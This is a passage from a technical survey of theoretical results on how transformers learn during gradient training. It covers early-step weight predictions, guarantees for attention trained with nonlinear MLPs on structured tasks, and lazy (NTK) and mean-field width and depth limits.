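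The approximation keeps only the largest term of each gradient while the weights are small. The output matrix has a gradient from the start and grows like τ = sη, the number of steps s times the learning rate η. The value matrices' gradient contains the output matrix, so they grow like τ²/2. The query–key matrices' gradient contains the product of both, which is of order τ³/2, so they grow like τ⁴/8. With zero initialization, the output, value and query–key matrices first change at steps 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

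Two tables of text statistics determine the directions. The first records which token directly follows which:

B_ij = P(i) [P(j|i) − 1/M]

where M is the size of the vocabulary. The second, Φ, records how often token j appears anywhere before token i, compared with its average. In the *TinyStories* data, B links "red" to "ball" and "truck", and Φ links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The product BᵀB measures how far two tokens follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad" do.

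| Matrix | Predicted early weights | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Output | τB | Which tokens directly follow the current one |
| Value | (τ²/2) ΦᵀBᵀ | Links from a context token to what tends to come later |
| Query–key | (τ⁴/8) Q | How well a context token predicts what follows the query token |

The table Q combines Φ and BᵀB with the positions of tokens in the training text. The value and output matrices together let "pond" in the context raise the score of "fish" and of words that occur in similar places. Attention to context tokens then increases when their contribution improves the prediction.

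Here the output matrix stores the direct associations, whereas in the model of Chen and colleagues the feed-forward layer does. Both receive the last token directly, without averaging over the context. The two results are consistent if direct access to the last token determines where these associations are stored, and they suggest that the output matrix and the feed-forward layers could share them in a full transformer.

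### How long the prediction lasts

The theorem by Im and colleagues covers L layers and sequences of length T for

s ≤ (1/η) min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

It also requires T ≥ 60, a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens and L ≤ √T/4. For their *TinyStories* model, with three layers, T = 200 and η = 0.005, the limit is five steps.

Even within this limit, the result for the query–key matrices is weak. The theorem bounds the error by 13τ⁵T, while the predicted term is at most (τ⁴/8)‖Q‖. The norms in the proof imply that ‖Q‖ is at most about 5 for T = 200. For small random initialization, the theorem requires η ≥ 1/T. The error bound is then larger than the predicted term at every step, so a query–key matrix of zeros would also satisfy it.

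In experiments, the prediction holds for much longer than the theorem guarantees. Im and colleagues trained the *TinyStories* model for 100 passes through the data, about 3,200 SGD steps. The cosine similarity between learned and predicted weights, which is 1 for identical directions, never fell below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times as large, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. Cosine similarity ignores size, so these results confirm the predicted directions of the weights but not their predicted growth rates.

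Im and colleagues also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model with the larger learning rate. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than a uniform guess. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.2 and 6.5, while removing it from a query–key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. The learned attention pattern matches the theory, but the model hardly uses it at this stage.

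Pythia-1.4B, another model from 2023, allows only an indirect comparison because its blocks contain MLPs and several heads. Im and colleagues fed it one token at a time and compared the similarities between the resulting vectors with those that the value formula predicts from 100,000 web texts. They similarly compared the query–key weights with Q. Early in training, the vectors matched the prediction closely in all layers, and the query–key weights matched closely in all layers but the first. The match then weakened, starting in the lower layers. Because each input was a single token, attention had no other tokens to draw on, so this test provides little evidence about how the model uses context.

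Leaving out the MLP's contribution to each layer's output had little effect on the match, except in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that the MLP may work much like the predicted value matrix early in training. Their theory doesn't include an MLP, so this remains a hypothesis.

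## Guarantees for nonlinear feed-forward layers on structured tasks

The theorems in the previous section use a linear feed-forward layer or none. A nonlinear layer is harder to analyze because which neurons an example trains can change whenever the attention or MLP weights change. Existing proofs that training reaches a small loss with a nonlinear layer avoid this problem either by choosing the data and starting weights so that the useful neurons stay active, or by training the layers one after the other.

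### A vote among image patches

*A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer for images, in which each token is a patch of the image. Each token is a noisy copy of one of M patterns and lies within distance τ of it. Only patterns 1 and 2 affect the label, which is +1 if more tokens carry pattern 1 and −1 if more carry pattern 2. Tokens carrying the more common of these two patterns are called label-relevant, and they make up a fraction α of all tokens on average. Tokens carrying the other are called confusion tokens.

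Each position's attention output passes through a ReLU layer with m neurons, and the model averages the results over positions. SGD trains the query, key and value matrices together with the lower MLP matrix. The top MLP weights stay at random values of ±1/√m. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), where y is the label and f is the model's output. Its derivative with respect to f is −y until the example reaches a margin of 1, so the error signal keeps a constant size during most of training. *JoMA* had to assume this.

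The lower MLP matrix starts with Gaussian weights, but the value, query and key matrices start as if from a pretrained model. They map the patterns to nearly orthonormal vectors, with an error of at most σ for values and δ for queries and keys. For patterns 1 and 2, the query and key directions are the same. Without errors, a query with pattern 1 therefore starts with a logit of 1 for tokens of the same pattern and 0 for all others.

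The theorem requires m to be at least of order M² ln N, where N is the number of training examples. Label-relevant tokens must also outnumber confusion tokens on average by a factor of e^(δ+τ)/(1 − σ − τ), which is about 1.36 for δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and no token noise. After a number of steps of order η^(−3/5)/α, the loss on new data is zero with probability at least 0.99. Apart from a tiny term that depends on η, this takes

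N ≥ C/(α − c(σ + τ))²

examples, for constants C and c. If the query and key matrices stay frozen, the requirement becomes C/(α²(α − σ − τ)²). With small errors and α = 0.1, that is a difference between 100 and 10,000 examples, before constants. Both numbers are only sufficient, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem doesn't prove that frozen attention needs more data. Their synthetic experiments do support the comparison, with a sample requirement close to proportional to 1/α² for trained attention and 1/α⁴ for frozen attention.

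The theorem shows how a nonlinear layer learns alongside attention, but the task requires neither a nonlinearity nor learned attention. Without token noise, a linear output layer that gives pattern 1 a score of +1, pattern 2 a score of −1 and all others zero produces the right sign with uniform attention.

### How useful neurons and concentrated attention reinforce each other

The main lemma follows what Li and colleagues call lucky neurons. For pattern 1, these are neurons with a positive top weight whose random initial weights happen to make them active when the query carries pattern 1. A wide enough layer has many of them. Training then forms a loop:

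1. The gradient adds the attended mixture of value vectors to each lucky neuron's weights. Irrelevant patterns occur with both labels and largely cancel, so the neuron grows mainly in the direction of pattern 1's value vector. It grows faster the more attention pattern 1 receives.
2. The value matrix gets its gradient through the same neurons. It moves the value vector of pattern 1 towards their weights, so the same tokens activate them more strongly.
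3. Because the lucky neurons now respond to pattern 1, its tokens help the prediction more than average. Their logits rise as the query and key vectors for pattern 1 grow longer.
4. Attention to pattern 1 increases, the mixture contains less of everything else, and the first step speeds up.

Neurons with negative top weights go through the same loop with pattern 2. The ReLU lets separate groups specialize because a neuron gets no gradient from inputs that leave it inactive. But the lucky neurons stay active on their own pattern throughout training, so their φ′ is always 1 there, and the proof doesn't need to cover useful neurons that switch off and on again.

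A calculation with two unknowns, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of how strong the loop can be. Suppose that the relevant tokens make up a tenth of the sequence and share one logit a, while all other tokens have a logit and a value of zero. A single active neuron has weight w for relevant tokens. If g is the total attention on these tokens, the prediction is f = gw, and the hinge loss with target +1 gives

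dw/dt = g

da/dt = w g(1 − g)

Starting from w = a = 0, the solution is:

| Time | Neuron weight w | Attention on relevant tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 9.3 | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 11.8 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 13.3 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 14.2 | 2.29 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

With attention frozen at 0.10, the weight would have to reach 10 for the same prediction, which takes until time 100. Half of the joint run passes with almost no change in attention, because the attention gradient is proportional to w. Dividing the two equations also gives a conservation law. If α is the initial share of relevant tokens, then

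½w² = a + α(e^a − 1)/(1 − α)

For small α and moderate a, this is close to the relation a = ½w² from *JoMA*.

The lower bound that Li and colleagues prove on the growth of the query and key vectors is too weak to show that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens within T steps. The bound is at most (1 + η)^T, up to constants, and T is only of order η^(−3/5), so for small η this factor is close to 1. In the experiments, attention did concentrate. With half of the tokens relevant and 5% confusion tokens, the relevant ones ended up with nearly all the attention.

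According to a separate proposition, every query comes to attend to the label-relevant tokens. But by the lemma's formulas, training lengthens the vectors of patterns 1 and 2 separately, so a confusion token attends mostly to other confusion tokens. The model can still identify the majority pattern because it averages over positions, and positions with that pattern outnumber the others. The experiment used only 5% confusion tokens, so it was unlikely to reveal this difference in attention.

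### Classifying from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means that a model learns a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the lucky-neuron argument to this setting.

Each input is the sum of one of M₁ relevant patterns and a smaller, randomly scaled irrelevant pattern. All patterns are orthogonal and, before scaling, have length β. Each task is defined by two relevant patterns, one labelled +1 and the other −1. Inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels. The prompt contains labelled inputs followed by an unlabelled query. On average, a fraction α of the labelled inputs contain one of the task's two patterns. The vectors q and −q represent the labels +1 and −1.

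Unlike the vote among patches, this task depends on attention. The model has no residual connection, and the query affects the output only through the attention weights, so with uniform attention the model would give every query the same answer.

SGD again trains the query, key, value and lower MLP matrices together under the hinge loss, with fixed top weights. The theorem guarantees a loss of order ε on all tasks of this form, including unseen ones, under these conditions:

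- The MLP has at least order M₁² ln M₁ neurons.
- Each batch contains at least order max(1/ε², M₁) ln M₁ prompts.
- Training prompts have a length of at least order (ln M₁)/α, and also at least order 1/(β²α).
- Training takes a number of steps of order M₁ √(ln M₁) / (η α^(2/3) β^(2/3)).

The accuracy ε affects the batch size but not the number of steps. Reducing α from 0.8 to 0.1 makes training take four times as long. The training tasks must give every pattern each label equally often, which M₁ of the M₁(M₁ − 1) possible tasks can achieve. With six patterns, six training tasks out of 30 are enough, and in the experiments the model's accuracy on the unseen tasks collapsed only with fewer than six.

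One lemma expresses the loop in a single formula. Per step, the query vector of an input grows along its own relevant pattern by at least order

η δ β⁴ ζ γ / M₁

Here δ is the initial scale of the query and key matrices, ζ is the smallest positive input to any ReLU neuron, and γ is the attention that goes to examples with the wrong pattern. Active neurons provide the signal, and the growth stops when γ reaches zero. By the end, all but a fraction of order 1/M₁^C of the attention goes to examples with the query's pattern, for any constant C > 1.

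The initialization helps a great deal. The query and key matrices start as δ times the identity on the input part of each token, with δ at most 0.2, so an example with the query's pattern begins with a logit about δ²β² higher than the others. For δ = 0.2 and β = 3, the length used in the experiments, it gets e^0.36 ≈ 1.43 times as much attention as an example with a different pattern. With α = 0.8 and a very long prompt, the attended labels already average about 0.15 in the correct direction before training. Training amplifies a matching rule that is present from the start, and the theorem doesn't show that a model could find this rule from random query and key matrices.

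The trained neurons again fall into two groups, one aligned with q and one with −q. On the input part, all of them align with the average of the relevant patterns. By the theorem, the model also handles patterns it never saw in training if they are combinations of the old ones whose coefficients sum to at least 1. This condition makes new patterns activate the neurons at least as strongly as old ones, because the inner product of a combination with the average pattern is its coefficient sum times β²/M₁. In tests with a three-layer GPT-2 model, the error stayed below 0.01 when the sum was at least 1 and grew when it was smaller.

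Li and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of neurons ends up with large weights and that removing the rest adds an error of at most order 1/√M₁. Removing a fraction R of the large neurons leaves an error of at least order R. In their experiment, about 15% of the neurons were small, and pruning did no harm until roughly that share had been removed.

### Training the feed-forward layer before attention

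Both proofs for joint training require orthogonal or nearly orthogonal patterns, fixed top weights and an initialization that already favours matching tokens. Staged training makes it possible to analyse richer tasks and architectures.

In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) use Markov chains in which each token depends on a few earlier tokens, called its parents, at fixed distances before it. The transition probabilities differ between sequences. To predict the next token, the model needs a generalized induction head, which matches all the relevant parents instead of a single preceding token.

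The model has two attention layers with a feed-forward layer between them. Each first-layer head attends to a window of M previous positions, with weights that depend only on distance. The feed-forward layer multiplies the outputs of different heads. For every set S of heads up to a given size, a trained coefficient c_S determines how much agreement on all the tokens selected by the heads in S contributes to the similarity between two positions. Because of the product, the term for a set covering two parents is zero if the positions agree on only one of them. A single number a then scales these similarities to give the logits for the second attention layer.

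Gradient flow trains these parts in three stages:

- The coefficients c_S come first. The most informative set of parents, according to a measure I(S) that penalizes large sets, comes to dominate exponentially fast.
- The first attention layer follows. The heads in that set concentrate on their parents, and the misplaced attention falls like 1/t.
- Finally, a grows, quickly at first and then slowly, until it reaches (ln L)/8 for sequences of length L.

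The result differs from an ideal matching rule by at most order L^(−1/8). Ignoring constant factors, this bound is still 0.1 when L is 100 million tokens.

Freezing the other parts gives the first stage a simple equation. For two sets S and S′, with C the sum of all squared coefficients,

d/dt ln(c_S²/c_S′²) ≈ (4a/C)(I(S) − I(S′))

The second attention layer affects the feed-forward layer through the factor a, which staged training holds constant. The theorem requires a to start at order L^(−3/2) or below, so the first stage lasts at least order L^(3/2) ln L. But under the same approximations, the initial growth rate of a is about Σ_S (c_S²/C) I(S), which doesn't shrink with L. If everything trained together, a would reach a constant size long before the first stage could end and would speed up the selection of parents.

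Chen and colleagues argue that the three stages should also appear in joint training because the stages have such different rates, and they report similar convergence in joint experiments. But those rates hold only while the other parts are frozen, so the proof doesn't establish the order of the stages in joint training.

The first attention layer also has little left to learn. Each head must start with a preference for its own distance, which Chen and colleagues describe as slightly breaking the symmetry. Their condition implies that each head starts with at least 28H/(28H + 1) of its attention on the token at that distance, where H is the number of heads, which equals the window size. With three heads, as in their experiment, this is at least 98.8%. The feed-forward layer can learn which heads to use first because the heads already copy the right tokens.

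### One step on the MLP, then a convex problem

In *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) put the ReLU layer before attention. Their prompts contain pairs (x_i, y_i), where x_i is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions and y_i is a polynomial of a single projection β · x_i, plus noise. The direction β and the polynomial change from task to task, but β always lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r at most of order √d.

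With h(x) for the outputs of the ReLU neurons, the model predicts the answer for a new x as

f = (1/N) Σ_i y_i h(x_i)ᵀ Γ h(x)

where Γ is a merged attention matrix without softmax. The nonlinearity is essential for this task. The polynomials have no constant or linear part, so y_i is uncorrelated with x_i. If h were linear, the sum would approach zero in a long prompt.

Training first takes one gradient step on the neurons' input weights, while Γ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are tiny and have random signs. The main term of this step points into the r-dimensional subspace, so one large step is enough to align the neurons with it. The algorithm then draws new biases, freezes the neurons and fits Γ by regularized least squares on fresh data. This problem is convex, so Oko and colleagues can use its exact minimum instead of following gradient descent.

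Let P be the highest degree of the polynomials and Q the lowest degree that they contain. The first step needs about d^(Q+1) r^Q training tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. The final error above the noise level is then at most about

√(r^(3P)/m + r^(4P)(1/T₂ + 1/N₂ + 1/N))

for m neurons, T₂ tasks of prompt length N₂ in the second stage, and a test prompt of length N. The dimension d has dropped out. A method that sees only the test prompt needs at least order d examples, because it has to find β among all d dimensions.

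In experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 model, the error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 overlapped when r was 8, but a larger r required longer prompts. The bound is far too loose for these runs, since r^(4P) is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for r = 8 and P = 4. The experiments trained all the model's layers for 100,000 steps, so they support the role of r but don't test the two-stage algorithm.

Staging prevents learned attention from influencing the features here, because the neurons change only once, in response to a random Γ. In the models by Li and colleagues, a neuron's gradient improves as attention concentrates, and attention improves as the neuron grows. Oko and colleagues don't need this loop because one gradient step already finds the subspace. They note that a model might need shorter prompts if it learned features from the prompt itself.

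### A matching rate of order 1/T

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (March 2026) gives the sharpest rate for joint training with a nonlinearity. A fixed teacher network generates the targets. For each of D positions, the teacher averages K of the input tokens, multiplies the average by a matrix V* and applies a function φ (ReLU, leaky ReLU or the identity). Convolution with average pooling has this form.

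The student has the same form. Its value matrix W_V takes the place of V*, and a softmax over trained position scores takes the place of the fixed averages. Both parts start at zero and train together on the population squared loss with Gaussian inputs. Once T exceeds order KD²/(η‖V*‖²), the loss above the noise level lies between two constant multiples of

KD⁴/(ηT)

The lower bound means a better analysis could not improve the rate for this algorithm. At a fixed step size, training takes 16 times as many steps when the number of positions doubles.

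The trained matrices keep fixed patterns, so the proof only has to track the factor by which W_V multiplies V* and the gap in score between the positions that the teacher averages and all the others. The factor tends to 1, but the other positions lose all their attention only if the gap becomes infinite. The gap grows like ln T, so the misplaced attention is of order 1/√T and the squared error is of order 1/T. Synthetic experiments showed the same 1/T rate for all three choices of φ.

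W_V acts like the lower matrix of an MLP, but there is no trained upper matrix after the nonlinearity to combine the neurons, and each output has its own target from the teacher. Attention depends only on position, so it cannot select tokens by content. When the teacher was the first layer of a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the student recovered most of the pooling pattern. It failed on patches at the edge of the image that are almost always blank and so provide no gradient.

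### Which weights each proof trains

None of these five guarantees covers attention trained together with both matrices of a nonlinear MLP. Chen and Luo train both layers of a tanh MLP in their analysis of small initial weights, but do not guarantee low loss.

| Work | Nonlinear part | What trains, and when | How attention starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | ReLU MLP after attention | Query, key, value and lower MLP matrices, all at every step | Favours tokens with the same pattern |
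| Li and colleagues, 2024 | ReLU MLP after attention | Query, key, value and lower MLP matrices, all at every step | Slightly favours examples like the query |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Products of head outputs, between two attention layers | Feed-forward coefficients, then first attention layer, then strength of the second | First layer almost fully concentrated, second almost uniform |
| Oko and colleagues, 2024 | ReLU layer before linear attention | One step on the ReLU layer's input weights, then an exact fit of the attention matrix | Tiny diagonal matrix with random signs |
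| *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, 2026 | ReLU or leaky ReLU on the attention output | Value matrix and merged key–query matrix, both at every step | Uniform |

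## Very wide and very deep networks: lazy and mean-field limits

The guarantees in the previous section depend on carefully structured data. Other theorems restrict the data less and instead simplify the network by letting the number of heads, neurons or layers go to infinity. Sums over many random weights then become predictable, as the average of many coin tosses does.

How the network scales these sums decides how far attention can move. Let h_i(X) be the contribution of head i to the prediction for a sequence X, including any neurons that read the head's output. With m heads, the two standard choices are

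lazy: f(X) = (1/√m) Σ_i h_i(X)

mean-field: f(X) = (1/m) Σ_i h_i(X)

### Why weights barely move in the lazy regime

With the factor 1/√m, the derivative of f with respect to one head's weights is of order 1/√m, so training moves those weights by about the same amount. These small changes add up across heads. With 10,000 heads, each head's weights move by about 0.01 and its output is multiplied by 0.01 in the sum, so the prediction can change by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Moving a weight of ordinary size by 0.01 leaves its gradient almost unchanged, so the linear approximation holds.

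For squared loss on N examples, gradient flow changes the prediction at

df(X)/dt = −Σ_j K(X, X_j) (f(X_j) − y_j)

K(X, X′) = ∇_θ f(X) · ∇_θ f(X′)

The function K, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the prediction for another. In the lazy regime, K stays close to its initial value, and training becomes kernel regression, a method that predicts from fixed similarities between inputs. The training errors then shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the N × N matrix of kernel values. A convergence proof has to show that λ starts above zero and that the weights never move far enough to change this.

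### From cubic to logarithmic width

*On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Chrysos and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof of this kind for one softmax head of width d_m, followed by a ReLU, an average over positions and a linear output layer. Gradient descent trains the query, key and value matrices and the output weights. The feed-forward matrix stays fixed at the identity, so the value matrix takes its place.

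With standard random initialization and the usual factor 1/√d_m in the logits, the loss falls exponentially to zero if d_m is at least of order N³, ignoring logarithms. The N² given in the abstract applies when the factor is 1/d_m instead. The dot product of two random vectors with d_m entries is about √d_m in size, so with the 1/d_m factor a logit starts near 1/√d_m, or 0.008 for a width of 16,384, and attention is almost uniform. In the infinite-width kernel that Wu and colleagues derive for this scaling, two sequences with the same average token are indistinguishable.

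The theorem also requires the tokens within each sequence to be linearly independent and different sequences to be sufficiently dissimilar. Wu and colleagues checked the dissimilarity condition on film reviews, where it looked reasonable. The width requirement is much stricter than their experiment needed. For 100 examples, N³ is a million, but training on 100 random sequences converged at widths of 100 and above.

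Wu and colleagues bound λ from below using only the output weights' contribution to the kernel, so the same bound would hold if attention were frozen at its random initial values. If the last hidden layer represents the N examples by linearly independent vectors, the output weights can fit any labels on their own.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, reduce the required number of heads to order ln N. In their model, each of m heads has its own merged query–key matrix W_i and one neuron:

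f(X) = (1/√m) Σ_i c_i φ(U_i · a_i(X))

Here a_i(X) is the head's attention average for a single fixed query, φ is a smooth bounded function such as tanh, and training changes c_i, U_i and W_i together. After k steps with a suitable step size, the average of the weights so far has a training loss of at most order

D²/√k + √(D ln(N/δ)/m) + √(D³/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, where D is the token dimension plus ln(m/δ′). The first term shrinks with training, and the other two shrink with the number of heads.

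The smaller width requires an assumption about the labels, because fitting N arbitrary labels takes roughly N parameters and the network's size grows only like ln N. Arda and colleagues assume that the labels come from a function that an infinitely wide version of the model can represent with small weight changes. If no such function matches the labels, an additional error remains. The algorithm also keeps training lazy by moving every head's weights back to within ρ/√m of their initial values after each step. In experiments with labels from the assumed class, the error fell roughly like 1/√m between 8 and 256 heads, as predicted.

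The bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. The attention gradient contains the matrix

Σ_t g_t x_t x_tᵀ − μμᵀ, with μ = Σ_t g_t x_t

which is the covariance of the tokens under the attention weights. This is the vector version of the factor g_i(b_i − f) in the minimal model. If no token vector is longer than 1, the matrix has a trace of at most 1, however many tokens there are.

### What is lost when attention hardly changes

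The projection in Arda and colleagues' algorithm directly limits how much attention can change during training. If the tokens and query have length at most 1, no logit can move by more than ρ/√m, where m is the number of heads, so the ratio between two attention weights can change by at most a factor of exp(2ρ/√m). For ρ = 3, the value in their experiments, this factor is 1.45 with 256 heads and 1.06 with 10,000. The initial random logits can differ from one another by much more than 2ρ/√m.

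Together, the small changes still help, since the attention matrices contribute their own term to the kernel. But no head learns to select a token that had little attention weight at the start. The feedback loop between attention and the output weights also disappears. Both gradients keep their initial form, so each logit moves in a direction set by the head's random initial output weights. The network must solve the task with roughly its initial attention patterns, which can require many heads, as Han and Ghoshdastidar's lower bound for fixed heads shows.

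Trained networks can easily leave this regime. When Wu and colleagues trained a one-layer vision transformer on handwritten digits, its attention map changed considerably, although their theorem does not require it to change.

### Full blocks as a moving distribution

The factor 1/m gives each head a smaller effect on the prediction, and multiplying the learning rate by m compensates for this. Each head's weights then move by an amount that doesn't shrink as m grows, so attention can change completely. In the limit, a probability distribution over weights replaces the list of individual heads.

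Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*, apply this to blocks with both attention and an MLP. Let Z hold the token vectors, and let A(Z, θ) and F(Z, w) be the outputs of one head and one MLP unit. Each of L blocks performs two residual updates:

Z ← Z + (1/2L)(1/M) Σ_j A(Z, θ_j)

Z ← Z + (1/2L)(1/M) Σ_j F(Z, w_j)

As L and M go to infinity, the steps merge into a differential equation in the depth s, which runs from 0 to 1:

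dZ/ds = ½ ∫ [A(Z, θ) + F(Z, w)] ρ(θ, w, s) dθ dw

Training moves the distribution ρ. Let P be the derivative of the loss with respect to the token vectors at depth s, and let λ now be the strength of weight decay. Every head and every MLP unit follows its own gradient:

dθ/dt = −½ ∇_θ E⟨A(Z, θ), P⟩ − λθ

dw/dt = −½ ∇_w E⟨F(Z, w), P⟩ − λw

Here ⟨A, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and E is the average over the data. If v combines both velocities, the distribution changes according to ∂ρ/∂t = −div(ρv), the equation for a fluid that moves without gaining or losing mass. This is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which is steepest descent when the distance between two distributions depends on how far the mass has to move.

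In this limit, neither velocity contains the other layer's weights directly. Attention and the MLP interact only through Z and P, which depend on all the layers. Within one block, attention changes the MLP's input by only about 1/L, so the direct link that *JoMA* describes, in which one MLP takes one attention average as input, becomes negligible.

For a fixed training time, Gao and colleagues prove that the loss of a finite network differs from that of the limit by at most

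C (1/L + √((δ + ln(L + 1))/M))

with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−δ). The constant C may grow exponentially with the training time.

### Which convergence conditions have proofs

The global convergence theorem by Gao and colleagues concludes that the squared loss eventually becomes small, up to a term proportional to λ, if M and L are large enough. It rests on four conditions:

- Either the attention heads or the MLP units can approximate any continuous function when combined, and their output is proportional to some of their weights.
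- The distribution of weights converges during training.
- The weights stay within a fixed bound.
- At some depth, the final distribution still covers a sufficiently rich set of weights.

The proof uses these conditions together to reach a contradiction. If training stopped at a poor solution while the network still contained every kind of unit, changing some unit along its gradient would lower the loss, so training would not have stopped. But the last three conditions describe the outcome of training, so nobody can check them at initialization. Gao and colleagues give informal reasons for them, call such assumptions "typically challenging to justify" and leave verifying them to future work.

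The approximation condition is also hard to satisfy, because the theorem requires the units to approximate every continuous map from one sequence of vectors to another. An MLP applied to each position separately cannot approximate a map in which one token's output depends on a different token. Standard attention can mix tokens, but reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs, so it cannot approximate every map either. Gao and colleagues regard the condition as well established for MLPs and discuss an example architecture in an appendix, but an ordinary block would need a weaker version of it.

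Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, represent both the tokens and the weights as distributions. They prove that the resulting coupled equations for the tokens, the loss derivatives and the weights have a unique solution, under assumptions that include weight decay and smooth gradients. One assumption is that a head's gradient changes at a bounded rate over the whole space of weights. Softmax attention generally satisfies this only in bounded regions, because a change in the queries has a larger effect when the value matrix is larger.

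Liu and Herty prove two convergence theorems. The first covers a single attention layer with fixed input tokens. The prediction is then linear in the distribution ρ, apart from a constant, so a convex loss is also convex in ρ. If training includes noise of strength β and a log-Sobolev inequality holds with constant κ, the gap between the regularized loss and its minimum shrinks like e^(−2βκt) from any starting point. The inequality rules out landscapes in which noisy weights stay trapped for very long. Liu and Herty assume that it holds throughout training and note that strong weight decay is enough to ensure this. But under strong weight decay, the landscape for each head has a single minimum. As the noise goes to zero, all heads converge to that minimum, and the layer can do no more than one head could.

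The second theorem covers deep networks. It requires a tangent kernel whose eigenvalues start between λ₀ > 0 and Λ and change at a rate of at most L_K as the distribution moves. The initial loss must exceed its minimum by no more than

λ₀⁴ / (16 L_K (λ₀ + 2ΛL_K))

For λ₀ = 0.1 and Λ = L_K = 1, this is about 0.000003, so training has to start almost at the solution. Liu and Herty state that they assume the bound on the kernel's rate of change. The theorem also covers only fitting the average output for one input distribution to one target. A real training set would need a kernel condition that holds across all its examples. Liu and Herty show that the existence results still hold when an MLP is added, but they do not extend either convergence theorem to that case.

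For deep attention-only networks, *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* verifies more of the kernel condition. For a given token distribution, the attention average as a function of the query is the gradient of a log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The kernel is nondegenerate exactly when the log-sum-exp functions of the training sequences are linearly independent, even after adding linear functions and constants. The paper proves this independence for several families, including almost all finite sets of tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Convergence still requires a small initial loss. The proof derives convergence from the value matrices' part of the kernel, so here too the guarantee doesn't depend on attention learning anything.

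*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) removes the condition on the initial loss for a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. Each head has a merged query–key matrix and a value matrix, and the initial distribution of weights must give every region of weight space some probability, as a Gaussian does. Under further technical conditions, if the distribution converges during training, its limit is a global minimum. The proof shows that at any worse limit, the value weights in some region of weight space would keep growing, which contradicts convergence. The result assumes convergence, which fails when the best solution lies at infinite weights, as with cross-entropy on data that the model can classify perfectly. The paper proves similar results for two-layer MLPs with GELU or SiLU, but not for an attention layer and an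 MLP together.

### Limits in which attention still learns

In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) study how attention and the MLP change during training as different dimensions grow. Their networks are close to ordinary transformers, with softmax attention, nonlinear MLPs, normalization and random initial weights, and they train all the matrices. They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting variables with the statistics of a typical one.

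We now use N for the key dimension of each head and assume that every block multiplies its attention and MLP outputs by 1/L^a, with a between ½ and 1.

| What goes to infinity | Scaling | What happens to attention |
|---|---|---|
| Key dimension N | Logits divided by N | Learns, but all heads become identical |
| Number of heads, with N fixed | Logits divided by N or √N | Learns, and the heads stay different |
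| Heads and depth L | a = ½ | Weights inside each block freeze |
| Heads and depth L | a = 1 | Learns, but the initial random features fade |
| Key dimension and depth | a = ½ | Remains uniform |

Dividing the logits by N makes them vanish at initialization, as in the degenerate case of Wu and colleagues. Attention can still learn because the mean-field scaling lets the keys and queries move much further, and they move in related directions, so their dot product grows like N instead of √N. The heads become identical because each one averages over so many coordinates that its random initialization no longer matters. In vision transformers after 2,500 training steps, the variance of the logits across heads fell like 1/N². With the usual division by √N, the heads stayed different, but Bordelon and colleagues prove that SGD then has no stable limit as N grows.

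For a network of L layers to change by a moderate amount, each layer has to contribute a change of about 1/L. If each layer's output is multiplied by 1/√L, its weights need to change by only about 1/√L, which is 0.1 for 100 layers and approaches zero as depth grows. If the output is multiplied by 1/L instead, the weights have to change by an amount that does not shrink with depth. But the randomly initialized layers then contribute almost nothing at first, and training starts more slowly.

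Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models on web text with Adam for 10,000 steps. Adding layers lowered the loss only a little, while adding heads lowered it under both scalings of the logits. Increasing the key dimension helped much more when they divided the logits by √N, which fits the prediction that identical heads waste capacity.

### What the limits predict about training

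The most practical result concerns learning rates. To keep the size of feature changes roughly constant as the network grows, Bordelon and colleagues derive these rules, with η₀ as a constant and H as the number of heads:

SGD: η₀ N H L^(2a−1)

Adam: η₀ L^(a−1) / √(N H)

If the number of heads quadruples, the learning rate should therefore quadruple with SGD and halve with Adam. For a = 1, Adam's rate doesn't depend on depth. The rule for Adam comes from a scaling argument, since the exact theory covers only SGD. The theory also keeps the number of training steps fixed while the network grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer.

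None of these results shows which tokens attention selects. In the mean-field equations, the data enter a head's velocity through Z and P, and the convergence theorems do not specify either for a particular task. For the occurrence language, such a theorem could at best show that the loss becomes small, not that attention concentrates on the target symbol or that the output weights separate first. The limiting equations contain this information in principle, but Bordelon and colleagues found that solving them in realistic settings took too much computation, so they trained large networks instead. One possible approach is to combine a limit with structured data. Petit and colleagues point to work by Kim and Suzuki that does this for an infinitely wide MLP followed by linear attention, also assuming timescale separation.

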